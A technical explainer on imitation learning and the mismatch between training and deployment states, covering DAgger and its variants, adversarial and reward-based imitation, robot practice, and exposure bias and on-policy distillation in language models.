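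In the corridor, one row above the middle, a step right adds one more penalised step than stepping back, and a step further up adds two. On the middle row, a step left adds no penalty, because only steps that end off the row are penalised. DAgger counts all three as equally wrong. With a cliff beside the row, a sideways step loses the rest of the run, so AggreVaTe's training focuses mostly on preventing that mistake. However, AggreVaTe needs a full run to measure the penalty for one action, whereas DAgger gets a label at every step.

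AggreVaTe's guarantee has the form

J(L) ≤ J(D) + T × (ε_class + ε_regret)

The term ε_regret is the average regret, as before. The term ε_class compares the best available policy with the demonstrator, using the costs Q on the states the learners reached. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that ε_class can be negative if the policy class contains a policy better than the demonstrator, so the learner can surpass the demonstrator. It also shows that DAgger is the special case in which the cost is the distance from the demonstrator's action. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the bound with an additional term, proportional to 1/N, for the demonstrator's part in early rounds.

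However, AggreVaTe does not solve the problem of the two paths. Its costs are based on the demonstrator finishing the run, so the cliff edge still looks safe.

MPC-Net also learns from costs. Its loss adds the immediate cost of an action to the action's effect on future costs, and penalizes physically impossible movements. A version trained to match the controller's commands learned to walk roughly as well as MPC-Net in the simplified training model, but broke the physical constraints more often. In a full physics simulator, it tended to fall after a few steps.

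### People who take over

People have more trouble than planners labelling states they did not reach. A driver asked for the right steering angle in someone else's run cannot feel how the car responds. Li and Zhang (2024) note in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* that labelling a run after the fact can produce inconsistent labels, and that letting the person take control can reduce the inconsistency.

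In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, the robot acts on its own while a person watches. When the robot gets into trouble, the person takes full control, brings it back to a safe state and then returns control. The method adds the actions the person took while in control to the training data. The person's judgement, rather than DAgger's random mixing, therefore determines who controls the robot.

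*DeMaVLA* (2026) describes such a procedure for a robot that folds clothes. An operator watches it fold various kinds of clothing and intervenes when its behaviour becomes unsafe, unstable or clearly poor. Interventions become less frequent as the policy improves, so their rate is a practical sign of whether to keep collecting data, though an imperfect one because it also depends on the operator's patience.

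Experiments by Wang and Kantor and by Hu and colleagues also support learning from takeovers. Hu and colleagues' robots learned more when the person first moved them back to a familiar position, so how a person intervenes matters as well as when.

Data from human-gated methods, in which a person decides when to take over, do not fully match the states the learner visits on its own. The person usually steps in after the mistake, so the action that caused the trouble may get no correction. The takeover also keeps the learner from reaching the states that would have followed, which it may still reach later without supervision. DAgger's bound assumes labels from a representative sample of the learner's states, so it does not directly apply to these methods.

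### Does asking the demonstrator save data?

Foster and colleagues question whether labels on the learner's own states are needed. Their bound for behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss is as good as the usual bound for DAgger when the policy shares parameters across time steps. They also prove that interaction cannot help in general, using a worst case with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, where the demonstrator can recover from any mistake by giving up 1 unit of reward. Even in this simple case, the learner's shortfall in reward after n runs is at least proportional to T/n, whether or not it can ask the demonstrator questions.

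This result counts whole runs. Li and Zhang count labelled states instead, which is closer to what a human demonstrator's time costs. Their algorithm, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that asks for one label per run:

1. Run the current learner and pick one of the states it reaches at random.
2. Ask the demonstrator for its action there.
3. Update the learner immediately, then start the next run.

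For a demonstrator without randomness that the policy class contains, they prove that after N labels, with probability at least 1 − δ,

extra cost ≤ μ × T × (log|Π| + 2 log(1/δ)) / N

Suppose we want to be 95% sure that the extra cost is at most 1 in the corridor with 1,000 candidate policies. With μ = 2 and T = 100, STAGGER needs about 2,600 labels, one from each of 2,600 runs. In the earlier calculation, behaviour cloning needed about 1,000 recorded runs, which contain 100,000 labelled states. Interaction therefore takes more runs here but far fewer labels, so the two theories do not conflict.

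A label on the learner's own state may cost more than a label from an ordinary demonstration. If it costs C times as much, Li and Zhang's comparison favours interaction when C is much smaller than R/μ, where R is the maximum total cost of a run. In the corridor R/μ is 50, so interaction can be worthwhile even if its labels cost several times as much. With the cliff, μ equals R and the advantage disappears. For a planner, C is close to 1 because it does a similar amount of computation in any state. Li and Zhang treat the learner's runs as free, which is reasonable in a simulator but not on a robot that may break.

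In tests on four simulated walking and running tasks with 1,000 steps per run, STAGGER often needed far fewer labels than behaviour cloning to reach a given performance. On several tasks it did at least as well with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks. These tasks have continuous actions, which the theorem does not cover.

Starting without demonstrations can be wasteful, though. Li and Zhang construct a problem in which a walker follows a cliff edge and sometimes moves onto a safe slope. A wrong action on the edge is fatal, while one on the slope leads to a rest area, where the walker stays until the run ends unless it knows the way out. The demonstrator never enters the rest area, so its recordings do not show how to leave. STAGGER could learn the way out from one label, but its early learners keep falling off the edge.

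A hybrid method, WARM-STAGGER, first rules out every policy that disagrees with the recorded demonstrations, then collects labels. In this problem it can match the demonstrator with relatively few recordings and a small, fixed number of label queries, while using only recordings or only queries takes far more data. The original DAgger has part of this advantage, since its first round normally uses the demonstrator's runs.

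On the four walking and running tasks, the hybrid method was competitive with STAGGER when both kinds of label cost the same. When interactive labels cost twice as much, a suitable mix of the two kinds performed better than either alone.

In special cases, interaction can also reduce the number of whole runs a learner needs. If a policy has separate parameters for each time step, Foster and colleagues' bound for DAgger replaces R with μ. They also describe a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but any poor first action is easy to correct at the second step. Behaviour cloning has to learn the pattern, which can take arbitrarily many runs, while DAgger needs only a few because it can get the first step wrong and learn the correction. In a similar task, AggreVaTe benefits in the same way from knowing the costs of the actions, but adding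 those costs to the demonstrator's recordings does not help a learner that never acts.

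## Matching the demonstrator by practice in the environment

DAgger requires someone to label the states the learner reaches, and often nobody is available to do this. The learner can still act, in a simulator or in the real world. It can learn from practice where its actions lead, and from the recordings which states the demonstrator kept to. With both, it can work out how to get back to those states from unfamiliar ones that nobody has labelled.

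### Occupancy matching

The occupancy measure of a policy π is how often each pair of state and action occurs when π runs:

ρ_π(s, a) = d_π(s) × π(a | s)

Behaviour cloning compares only the second factor, and only on the demonstrator's states. Occupancy matching trains the learner L until the whole of ρ_L is close to the demonstrator's ρ_D. The expected cost of a run is T times the average cost over ρ, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected cost, whatever the cost function is. If they differ, let Δ be half the sum of the absolute differences over all pairs. With costs between 0 and 1 per step,

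J(L) − J(D) ≤ T × Δ

In the corridor, the greedy demonstrator stays on the middle row and always steps right. The learner that slips upwards with probability 0.001 and never returns does something else on 4.9% of its steps. If we count by row and ignore the column, Δ is 4.9% and the bound is 4.9 steps, which equals this learner's loss.

The learner now practises and receives a penalty of 1 each time it produces a combination of row and action that the demonstrator never produced. If it slips at step 20 of 100 and keeps stepping right, it receives 80 more penalties. If it steps back down instead, it receives only one more, because the demonstrator never took that step. A learner that tries both will learn to step back, although the recordings contain no example of it.

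This works because the learner can still reach the middle row. At the bottom of a cliff, every action is equally bad, so practice can only teach the learner to avoid falling.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

When states are camera images, almost every state is new, so penalising everything absent from the recordings would penalise good behaviour too. The learner needs a cost function that generalises. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain the method as preparing for the worst case. It finds the cost function under which the learner's current policy does worst relative to the demonstrator, improves the policy against that cost function, and repeats. If the true cost function is among those considered, a learner that does no worse than the demonstrator in the worst case also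 does no worse on the real task.

Early methods of this kind considered only weighted sums of a few hand-chosen features, and lost the guarantee if the true cost was not such a sum. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a neural network instead. Their method, known as GAIL, trains a classifier D to tell the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's. D(s, a) is close to 1 for pairs that look like the learner's and close to 0 for pairs that look like the demonstrator's. The learner minimises, and the classifier maximises,

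average of log D(s, a) over the learner's runs + average of log(1 − D(s, a)) over the demonstrator's runs − λ × H(L)

H(L) measures the randomness of the learner's actions. Ho and Ermon set its weight λ to zero in all but one of their tasks. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current learner and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the classifier to separate them from the demonstrator's.
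3. Adjust the learner by reinforcement learning, with log D(s, a) as the cost of each step, and limit how far the policy can move in one update.

A perfect classifier would output ρ_L / (ρ_L + ρ_D), which depends only on the density ratio for the pair. This is 1/2 where the two policies behave alike and 1 for a pair that only the learner produces. In the corridor, a classifier given only rows and actions would output about 0.49 for a rightward step on the middle row and 1 for anything off it. The costs are −0.72 and 0, so each step off the row has a cost 0.72 higher than a step on it, without anyone having to specify that penalty.

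Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with recorded runs of about 50 state-action pairs each. On Humanoid, GAIL matched the demonstrator at every dataset size, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance. On Reacher, a simple arm task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. These datasets were small, and cloning did well with more data in the tests by Spencer and colleagues, so GAIL's advantage is probably largest when demonstrations are scarce.

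GAIL reduces the number of demonstrations needed but not the amount of practice. It took about as many steps in the environment as the demonstrator had taken to learn the task from the true cost function. Without that practice, the exponential lower bounds for continuous control would also apply to adversarial imitation.

### Fixed rewards for staying near the data

In GAIL the cost function changes whenever the classifier does, which can make training unstable. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) replaces the classifier with fixed rewards of 1 for each recorded step of the demonstrator and 0 for each step the learner takes in practice. The learner estimates the future reward of each action from batches made up of half demonstrations and half practice.

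With estimates of future reward, the learner also values states that lead back to the demonstrated ones. Suppose a reward one step later counts for 1% less. Stepping right along a very long middle row is then worth about 100. From one row above, stepping back is worth 99, stepping right once and then back is worth 98, and never returning is worth nothing.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land on a target. In one version, the learners practised and were scored from a starting position that never appeared in the demonstrations. The table gives the best success rate over 100 consecutive attempts during training.

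| Method | Usual start | Undemonstrated start |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 93% | 7% |
| GAIL | 93% | 67% |
| SQIL | 88% | 89% |
| SQIL without practice data | 87% | 12% |
| SQIL with practice data from random actions | 82% | 47% |

The last two rows show that rewarding the demonstrations achieved little without practice, and that practice helped much more when the learner chose its own actions, because the data then covered the states it reached.

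In a racing game with image inputs, a car that started at right angles to the track scored 375 with SQIL and −45 with behaviour cloning, compared with 480 for the demonstrator. GAIL scored no better than random driving, even from the usual start.

One weakness of SQIL is that as the learner improves, its correct steps also enter the data with a reward of 0, so the average reward for copying the demonstrator falls towards one half. Reddy and colleagues recommend stopping training once the loss has settled. They also describe a hidden bias in common versions of GAIL. If the learned reward is always positive, the learner can collect more reward by prolonging the run, even when that doesn't suit the task.

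Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, detect unfamiliar states in another way. They clone the demonstrator several times, each time on a different resample of the recordings. The clones should agree where there is plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. During practice, the learner pays 1 when the clones' disagreement about its action is unusually high and earns 1 otherwise. It also keeps training on the demonstrations. Under idealised assumptions, the method satisfies

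J(L) − J(D) ≤ 3 × μ × κ × T × η

where η is here the error that training leaves in each loss. The coefficient κ is small if one can divide the states into a part that the demonstrator covered well and a part where the clones disagree strongly. For Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example, κ is at most about 12 at any horizon, so the quadratic growth disappears.

This can fail in the corridor. Five networks trained only on the label "right" may all predict "right" in every row. They would then agree off the middle row too, so the learner would have no incentive to return to it.

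The continued training on demonstrations matters because disagreement measures only whether a choice is familiar. Brantley and colleagues describe a demonstrator that takes a wrong action on 10% of its visits to one state. With enough data, all the clones learn to take that action at the same rate, so they agree about it. A policy that always takes the wrong action there then receives no larger a penalty than one that never does. An epsilon-greedy demonstrator whose executed actions serve as labels would create the same problem in every state.

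With 1 to 20 recorded demonstrations for each of six Atari games, the disagreement-based method beat behaviour cloning in most cases, often by a wide margin. GAIL learned no useful policy on these games, even after a search over its settings. On six continuous control tasks, cloning was already strong, and the method clearly improved on it only on Walker2D. GAIL did better than the method on two of these tasks and worse on two others.

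### Why matching a small sample can mislead

Occupancy matching treats the recorded frequencies as the target, but in a small dataset some of those frequencies are due to chance. Suppose the demonstrator's correct action leads to a good or a bad position with equal probability, and the run then stays there. In 100 recorded runs, the bad position could easily come up 55 times. A learner that matches this exactly must sometimes take a wrong action, so that an extra 5% of its runs end in the bad position. Behaviour cloning would avoid this by copying the correct action.

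Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022) use an example like this in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* to prove that the loss from plain matching can be proportional to T/√n, where n is the number of recorded runs. Matching does better in their second example, where the demonstrator's action can lead to many different states, some of which are missing from a small dataset. Cloning doesn't learn what to do in the missing states, while a learner that practises discovers which action leads back to recorded ones.

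Their remedy, replay estimation, improves the target before matching it:

1. Clone the demonstrator on half of the recordings.
2. Run the clone many times in a simulator, and score how reliable it is in each state.
3. Estimate the demonstrator's frequencies from the simulated runs for as long as the clone has been reliable, and from the other half of the recordings after that.
4. Train the learner to match the combined estimate.

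In the example, the clone repeats the correct action thousands of times, and the estimated share of bad positions moves from 55% towards the true 50%.

The table gives the worst-case extra cost for a problem with S states, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | S × T² / n |
| Plain matching | T × √(S/n) |
| Replay estimation | The smaller of S × T^1.5 / n and T × √(S/n) |

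With 10 states and 100 steps, the bound for cloning falls below the bound for plain matching only after 100,000 recorded runs, while the bound for replay estimation does so after 1,000. Rajaraman and colleagues devised an earlier method for small problems with known dynamics, and replay estimation extends it to larger problems.

In practice, the reliability score is a guess, and Swamy and colleagues tried several versions of it, including disagreement among clones. Replay estimation did better than plain matching in simulated walking and hopping tasks with added noise.

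### Adding a reward for the task

All these methods aim to equal the demonstrator. If an engineer can write down even part of what the task requires, the learner can also practise for that. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, did this at Waymo with over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. Their learner maximises

expected reward on its own runs + λ × average log-probability of the human's action on the recorded states

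Both terms guide the learner in familiar states, but in unfamiliar ones the recordings give little guidance and the learner relies mainly on the reward. Because imitation already teaches ordinary driving, the reward could be very simple. It penalises the car for coming within a metre of another road user or the road's edge, and the penalty grows as the car gets closer.

The researchers ranked ten-second scenes by how likely an existing planner was to have a collision or near miss when driving them in simulation. The table shows results for learners trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. A failure is any collision or departure from the road, and progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver's.

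| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combination failed 38% less often than adversarial imitation, the better of the two imitators. Over all scenes it had no advantage over adversarial imitation, which fits the view that imitation is enough where data are plentiful. The combined learner also covered less ground, which may have made it safer. But slowness alone can't explain the result, because the learner trained only on the reward was even slower and failed more often. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little harm to safety.

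These figures are less certain because the simulator replayed the other road users' recorded movements, so they could not react to the car. In a sample of 40 failures by the combined learner, 15 were collisions in which another road user ran into the car after it had departed from the recording, compared with 6 of 40 for the adversarial imitator. A real driver might have braked in some of these cases. A learner that practises among road users who never react also gets no experience of how people respond to its unusual moves.

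### Practice on real robots

A robot that practises on the real task avoids simulator errors, but it collects data slowly. Gao and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning methods that update the policy as it acts often need a great many samples and can be unstable for large robot models. One alternative is to collect practice data in batches and retrain the policy between them.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, applied this approach at the company Physical Intelligence. Their model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs chunks of robot movement. After training on demonstrations, it improves in rounds:

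1. The robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts an operator also takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network learns to predict, from any moment of an attempt, how many steps remain until success. Failures count as a very large number.
3. Each recorded action gets the label "positive" or "negative", depending on whether it improved the outlook by more than a set amount. Corrections by the operator always count as positive.
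4. The policy trains on all the data with this label as an extra input. In use, the input is always "positive".

The labels let the model learn from poor attempts without copying them. For example, when the epsilon-greedy walker is one row off the middle, it steps back 92.5% of the time. If only those steps back are labeled "positive", a policy given that label will always step back.

The tasks included folding varied laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso. On the hardest tasks, laundry and espresso, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. The gains came from both autonomous attempts and human corrections, and these figures do not show how much each contributed. Amin and colleagues argue that corrections alone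 would not have been enough, since operators are inconsistent and cannot easily make a robot faster.

Many failures do more harm than a failed espresso. In the corridor with cliffs, a learner has to fall before it can learn anything about the cliff from practice. Starting from a cloned policy reduces accidents but does not eliminate them. Practising inside a learned model of the world is safer, but Gao and colleagues warn that the policy may exploit the model's errors and appear to perform better than it would in the real environment.

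### Learning from recorded exploration

Offline reinforcement learning is a safer option, in which the learner trains on a fixed dataset of actions and rewards. The learner does not act during training, so it needs data that show the results of bad actions as well as good ones. In 1,000 runs with ε = 0.1, the epsilon-greedy walker steps from one row off the middle back to the middle about 4,700 times, but from that row it also steps right about 130 times and further out about 130 times. The penalties that follow show which action is best. In the greedy walker's data, every step has the same reward, so the rewards add no information.

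In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) prove that rewards cannot help in the worst case when the data come from a perfect demonstrator and nothing more is assumed about the task. This is because the loss comes from states missing from the data, where offline reinforcement learning and behavioral cloning can both only guess. Even with such data, offline reinforcement learning can do better if few states require exactly the right action.

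When the demonstrator makes errors, however, a cloned policy may copy them, while an offline learner can use the rewards to avoid them, and its bound falls to zero as the data grow. Kumar and colleagues also show that sufficiently noisy data with rewards can produce a better policy than cloning the same amount of expert data, especially on long tasks. Their experiments in mazes, robot manipulation and Atari games support this.

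They analyse a conservative algorithm, which subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward of any action that is rare in the data. The penalty addresses the problem that caused the passive Atari agents of Ostrovski and colleagues to fail.

Offline reinforcement learning may not need special protection against missing data if the dataset is broad enough. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) let a policy explore without any task reward, then added rewards for a chosen task to the recorded steps and trained a new policy on the result. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms without such protection matched or outperformed the leading offline methods on this dataset.

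An engineer can reuse one exploratory dataset for several tasks in this way if each task's reward can be calculated from the recorded states. But collecting the data still requires exploring widely enough to reach the states that matter, which carries the same risk of accidents as any other practice in the environment.

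## The mismatch in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the horizon T is the length of the response in tokens. The model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the decoding method turns these probabilities into a policy. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while sampling draws a token according to the probabilities. When sampling doesn't pick the most likely token, it usually picks another that the model rates as fairly likely, unlike an epsilon-greedy policy.

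When a model answers a single question, the environment only appends each token to the text. An agent that uses tools also receives the results of its commands, so its state is the whole record of the interaction. Treating each turn as one action is often convenient for such an agent.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of existing text, and often train it again on examples of good answers. Both stages are behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. In training, the model makes each prediction from text somebody else wrote, but in use it predicts from text it wrote itself. Language-model researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

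### Scheduled sampling

An early remedy came from Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They mixed the model's own tokens into the training text. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) sets out the procedure, which repeats three steps along each training text:

1. Train the model to predict the original next token from the text so far.
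2. Draw a token from the model's own probabilities.
3. Add the model's token to the text so far with probability p, and the original token otherwise.

Bengio and colleagues began training with the original text and gradually replaced more of its tokens with the model's own, until most were the model's. They reported significant improvements on several tasks and used the method in their winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning contest.

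In the same year, the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár objected that the method trains the model towards the wrong target. Suppose half the training texts read "New York" and half read "Los Angeles", and the model writes each first word half the time. If the original text is "New York" and the model's draw replaces "New" with "Los", the label for the next word is still "York". Over the whole dataset, the label after "Los" is "York" with probability p/2. At p = 1, the best prediction of the second word ignores the first, so half the model's texts would read "Los York" or "New Angeles".

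More data can't fix this, because the training objective itself favors the mixed-up texts. DAgger avoids the problem because the demonstrator supplies the word that should follow "Los". Scheduled sampling has no demonstrator, so it reuses the word that followed "New" in the original text. The harm is probably small when the input largely determines the text, because the words the model samples then usually match the original ones.

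### Drift and recovery

Exposure bias matters more if a model's mistakes make further mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the case where mistakes don't have this effect. If each step succeeds independently with probability a, and the model never corrects an error, a task of t steps succeeds with probability aᵗ. The success rate falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(a) steps, so small gains in accuracy allow much longer tasks. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases that number of steps from 69 to 693.

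To test whether accuracy stays constant, researchers gave seven models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns.

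The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the runs went on. To find out why, they replaced the record of earlier turns with one containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the proportion of errors rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free record, but errors in the record lowered their accuracy too.

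Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and text full of errors is most likely to continue with more errors. If so, the problem resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, and training on more text from the same demonstrators would not remove it.

Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get answers right rather than to continue text plausibly. Another is that the record left out their earlier reasoning, so they worked out each turn afresh. Removing old turns from the record also helped models that did not reason, which supports the second explanation without ruling out the first. Removing turns works only in tasks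 where they are no longer needed. Instructing models to check their previous total helped less. It improved the Gemma models' results at first but used up their context sooner, and it made almost no difference to the Qwen3 reasoning models.

Adding up numbers is an artificial task, so the researchers also read annotated failures of agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They estimate that a similar pattern of repeated mistakes appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These figures are rough because deciding which step was wrong often requires judgement.

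### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains a learner to copy another model, usually a larger one. In off-policy distillation the demonstrator writes the training text, so this is behaviour cloning. In on-policy distillation the learner writes the text and the demonstrator scores it. A clear account is Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, which the AI company published in October 2025 and which credits DAgger as an inspiration. Each round has four steps:

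1. The learner writes responses to a set of prompts.
2. The demonstrator processes each response and calculates the probability it would have given to every token, based on the text before that token.
3. Each token receives a penalty of log L − log D, where L is the learner's probability for the token and D is the demonstrator's.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the learner to reduce these penalties, and the next round begins with the new learner.

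The average penalty in a given state is the reverse KL divergence:

KL(L ‖ D) = average of [log L(token | text so far) − log D(token | text so far)] over tokens drawn from L

This divergence is zero only if the two models give the same probabilities. Behaviour cloning minimises the forward divergence, which swaps L and D and averages over the demonstrator's tokens.

Suppose a prompt asks for the value of 5 + 2 × 3 and each response has two tokens. The first is "11" or the incorrect "21". The second is a full stop or "wait", which begins a correction. After "11", both models always write a full stop. The table gives the other probabilities.

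| Text so far | Next token | Learner's probability | Demonstrator's probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 11 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.405 |
| The prompt | 21 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.386 |
| The prompt, then 21 | Full stop | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.504 |
| The prompt, then 21 | Wait | 0.1 | 0.8 | −2.079 |

The average penalty for the first token is 0.6 × (−0.405) + 0.4 × 1.386 = 0.311. After "21", the average penalty for the second token is 0.9 × 1.504 + 0.1 × (−2.079) = 1.146. The learner writes "21" in 40% of its responses, so the average total is

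0.311 + 0.4 × 1.146 = 0.769

About 60% of this total comes from the state after the mistake. That state would appear in only 10% of the demonstrator's own responses. Training on the learner's responses makes "21" less likely and makes "wait" more likely after a "21".

The penalty for "21" is 1.386 whether or not the learner then corrects itself, because each token's score does not depend on what follows. In this respect the method is closer to DAgger than to AggreVaTe, which counts later losses. Thinking Machines found that including later penalties did not improve results.

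In one of the company's examples, a learner treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooked that the ice would melt. The tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning received large penalties, but the wrong final answer did not, because it followed naturally from the text before it.

Training that scores only the learner's tokens cannot reward a token the learner never writes, such as "wait". Developers therefore usually begin with off-policy distillation, which trains the learner on tokens it would not have chosen.

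### Costs and gains

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes this sequence for six smaller models in the Qwen3 family. The models first trained on responses from larger models, then generated their own and learned to match a larger model's probabilities on them. The report compares this second stage, on-policy distillation, with reinforcement learning, which gives each response a single score. The comparison uses benchmarks including AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

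| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation achieved more than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute. Both methods train on the learner's own text, so the advantage must come from the demonstrator and its feedback on every token. The result therefore does not show that exposure bias was the problem. Measuring the benefit of training on the learner's own states would require comparing on-policy distillation with additional off-policy distillation.

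Thinking Machines made a partial comparison of this kind. A learner with 8 billion parameters scored 60% on AIME'24 after off-policy distillation on 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% in about 150 training steps, using about 77,000 prompts. Extrapolating from the trend up to 400,000 prompts, the company estimates that off-policy distillation would have needed about 2 million to reach the same score, though it did not train such a model. Training on 2 million prompts would take 9 times as much computation as the on-policy training, or about 30 times if the demonstrator's responses also had to be generated.

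In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers improved a model by reinforcement learning, then used the result as the demonstrator for the original model. The learner came close to the demonstrator's score on AIME'24 after training on 5,120 of its own responses to a single mathematics prompt. This suggests that a learner's many attempts at one problem can cover a wide variety of states.

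A model's own responses can become off-policy as it trains on them. When researchers trained Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of its own responses, it became worse at following instructions. They suggest that each batch of training changed the model slightly, so the remaining responses no longer matched what it would write. On-policy distillation avoids this by collecting new responses as the model changes.

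Other developers have adopted the method. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for small models that take images as well as text. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on its own responses, with more than ten specialised demonstrators scoring them.

### When the demonstrator meets unfamiliar text

On-policy distillation can also create a mismatch for the demonstrator, which has to continue text unlike its own. *Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by cutting off a learner's solutions to competition mathematics problems and having the demonstrator, Qwen3-4B, finish them. The table shows how often the final answer was correct. The middle row is for the same demonstrator after extra training, explained below.

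| Share of the learner's solution provided | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrator | 61.0% | 32.8% | 28.9% | 24.8% | 22.4% |
| Adapted demonstrator | 54.4% | 50.5% | 49.9% | 48.6% | 47.7% |
| Learner | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The learner's accuracy is the same in every column because a learner that finishes its own solution is writing an ordinary response. The original demonstrator led the learner by 48.5 percentage points when it started from scratch, but by 9.9 points when it continued from the first 90% of a learner's solution. The learner therefore had much less to learn from it in the later parts of a response.

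This drop may also have causes other than unfamiliarity. It is harder to reach a correct answer from a solution that has already gone wrong, and a long partial solution leaves less room to recover. Zhang and colleagues did not test partial solutions of the same length from other sources, so they cannot separate these effects.

To adapt the demonstrator, they cut the learner's solutions at random points and used reinforcement learning to train the demonstrator to reach the correct answer from there. This recovered about two thirds of the drop at 90%, which means much of the drop was avoidable. They then froze the demonstrator and distilled it as usual. The learner's average accuracy was 35.3%, up from 31.5% with the original demonstrator. A demonstrator that received the same amount of reinforcement learning, but always started its solutions from scratch, produced a learner with 32.0% accuracy.

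The adapted demonstrator was worse than the original at solving problems on its own but taught the learner more. In two other pairs of models, adaptation raised the learner's accuracy by 3.0 and 0.8 points over ordinary on-policy distillation. The researchers trained each version only once, so the smallest gain could be due to chance.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Should Think Ahead*, found that the demonstrator's uncertainty about the next token falls as it writes its own continuation of a learner's text, but not as it follows the learner's continuation. They therefore had the demonstrator write short continuations from points where the two models strongly disagreed, and used these continuations as additional training text.

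Longer continuations give less noisy labels, but they also lead away from the states the learner would reach. In their analysis, the best length is proportional to

√(A / (B × κ))

where A measures the noise in the labels, κ limits how much the two models diverge per token, and B measures how strongly that divergence distorts training. The continuation should therefore be shorter when the models differ more. Zhou and colleagues report better results than ordinary on-policy distillation in both mathematics and programming.

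### States that the learner rarely reaches

Training on the learner's own states leaves out good paths that only the demonstrator would take. A learner that rarely writes the first step of a better solution gets little practice at the steps that follow. In *CoRD*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this gap on two fixed sets of partial solutions, one that the learner reached on its own and one that it reached by sampling from the demonstrator's probabilities. Before distillation, the reverse KL divergence between the learner and the demonstrator was 1.5 to 2.4 times as large on the second set.

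On-policy distillation narrowed this gap slowly. After 40 training steps, it had reduced the divergence on the demonstrator's states by 15.0% for a learner with 4 billion parameters and by 37.4% for one with 1.7 billion. CoRD (coupled-rollout distillation) reduced it by 21.7% and 44.4% in the same number of steps.

CoRD keeps the same loss but moves the learner's text towards the demonstrator's. It draws each token from a compromise between the two models:

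q(token) ∝ L(token)^(1−α) × D(token)^α

At α = 0 the method is ordinary on-policy distillation, and at α = 1 the text is sampled from the demonstrator's probabilities. Chen and colleagues mostly use α = 0.6. The learner proposes a token, and the method keeps it with probability q/L, or always if q is larger than L. Otherwise it substitutes a token that is more probable under q than under the learner.

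In the arithmetic example, the learner writes "11" 60% of the time and the demonstrator writes it 90% of the time. The compromise at α = 0.6 is 81%. The method therefore keeps every "11" that the learner proposes and replaces slightly more than half of its "21"s. Some responses still contain the mistake, so the learner continues to train on correcting it.

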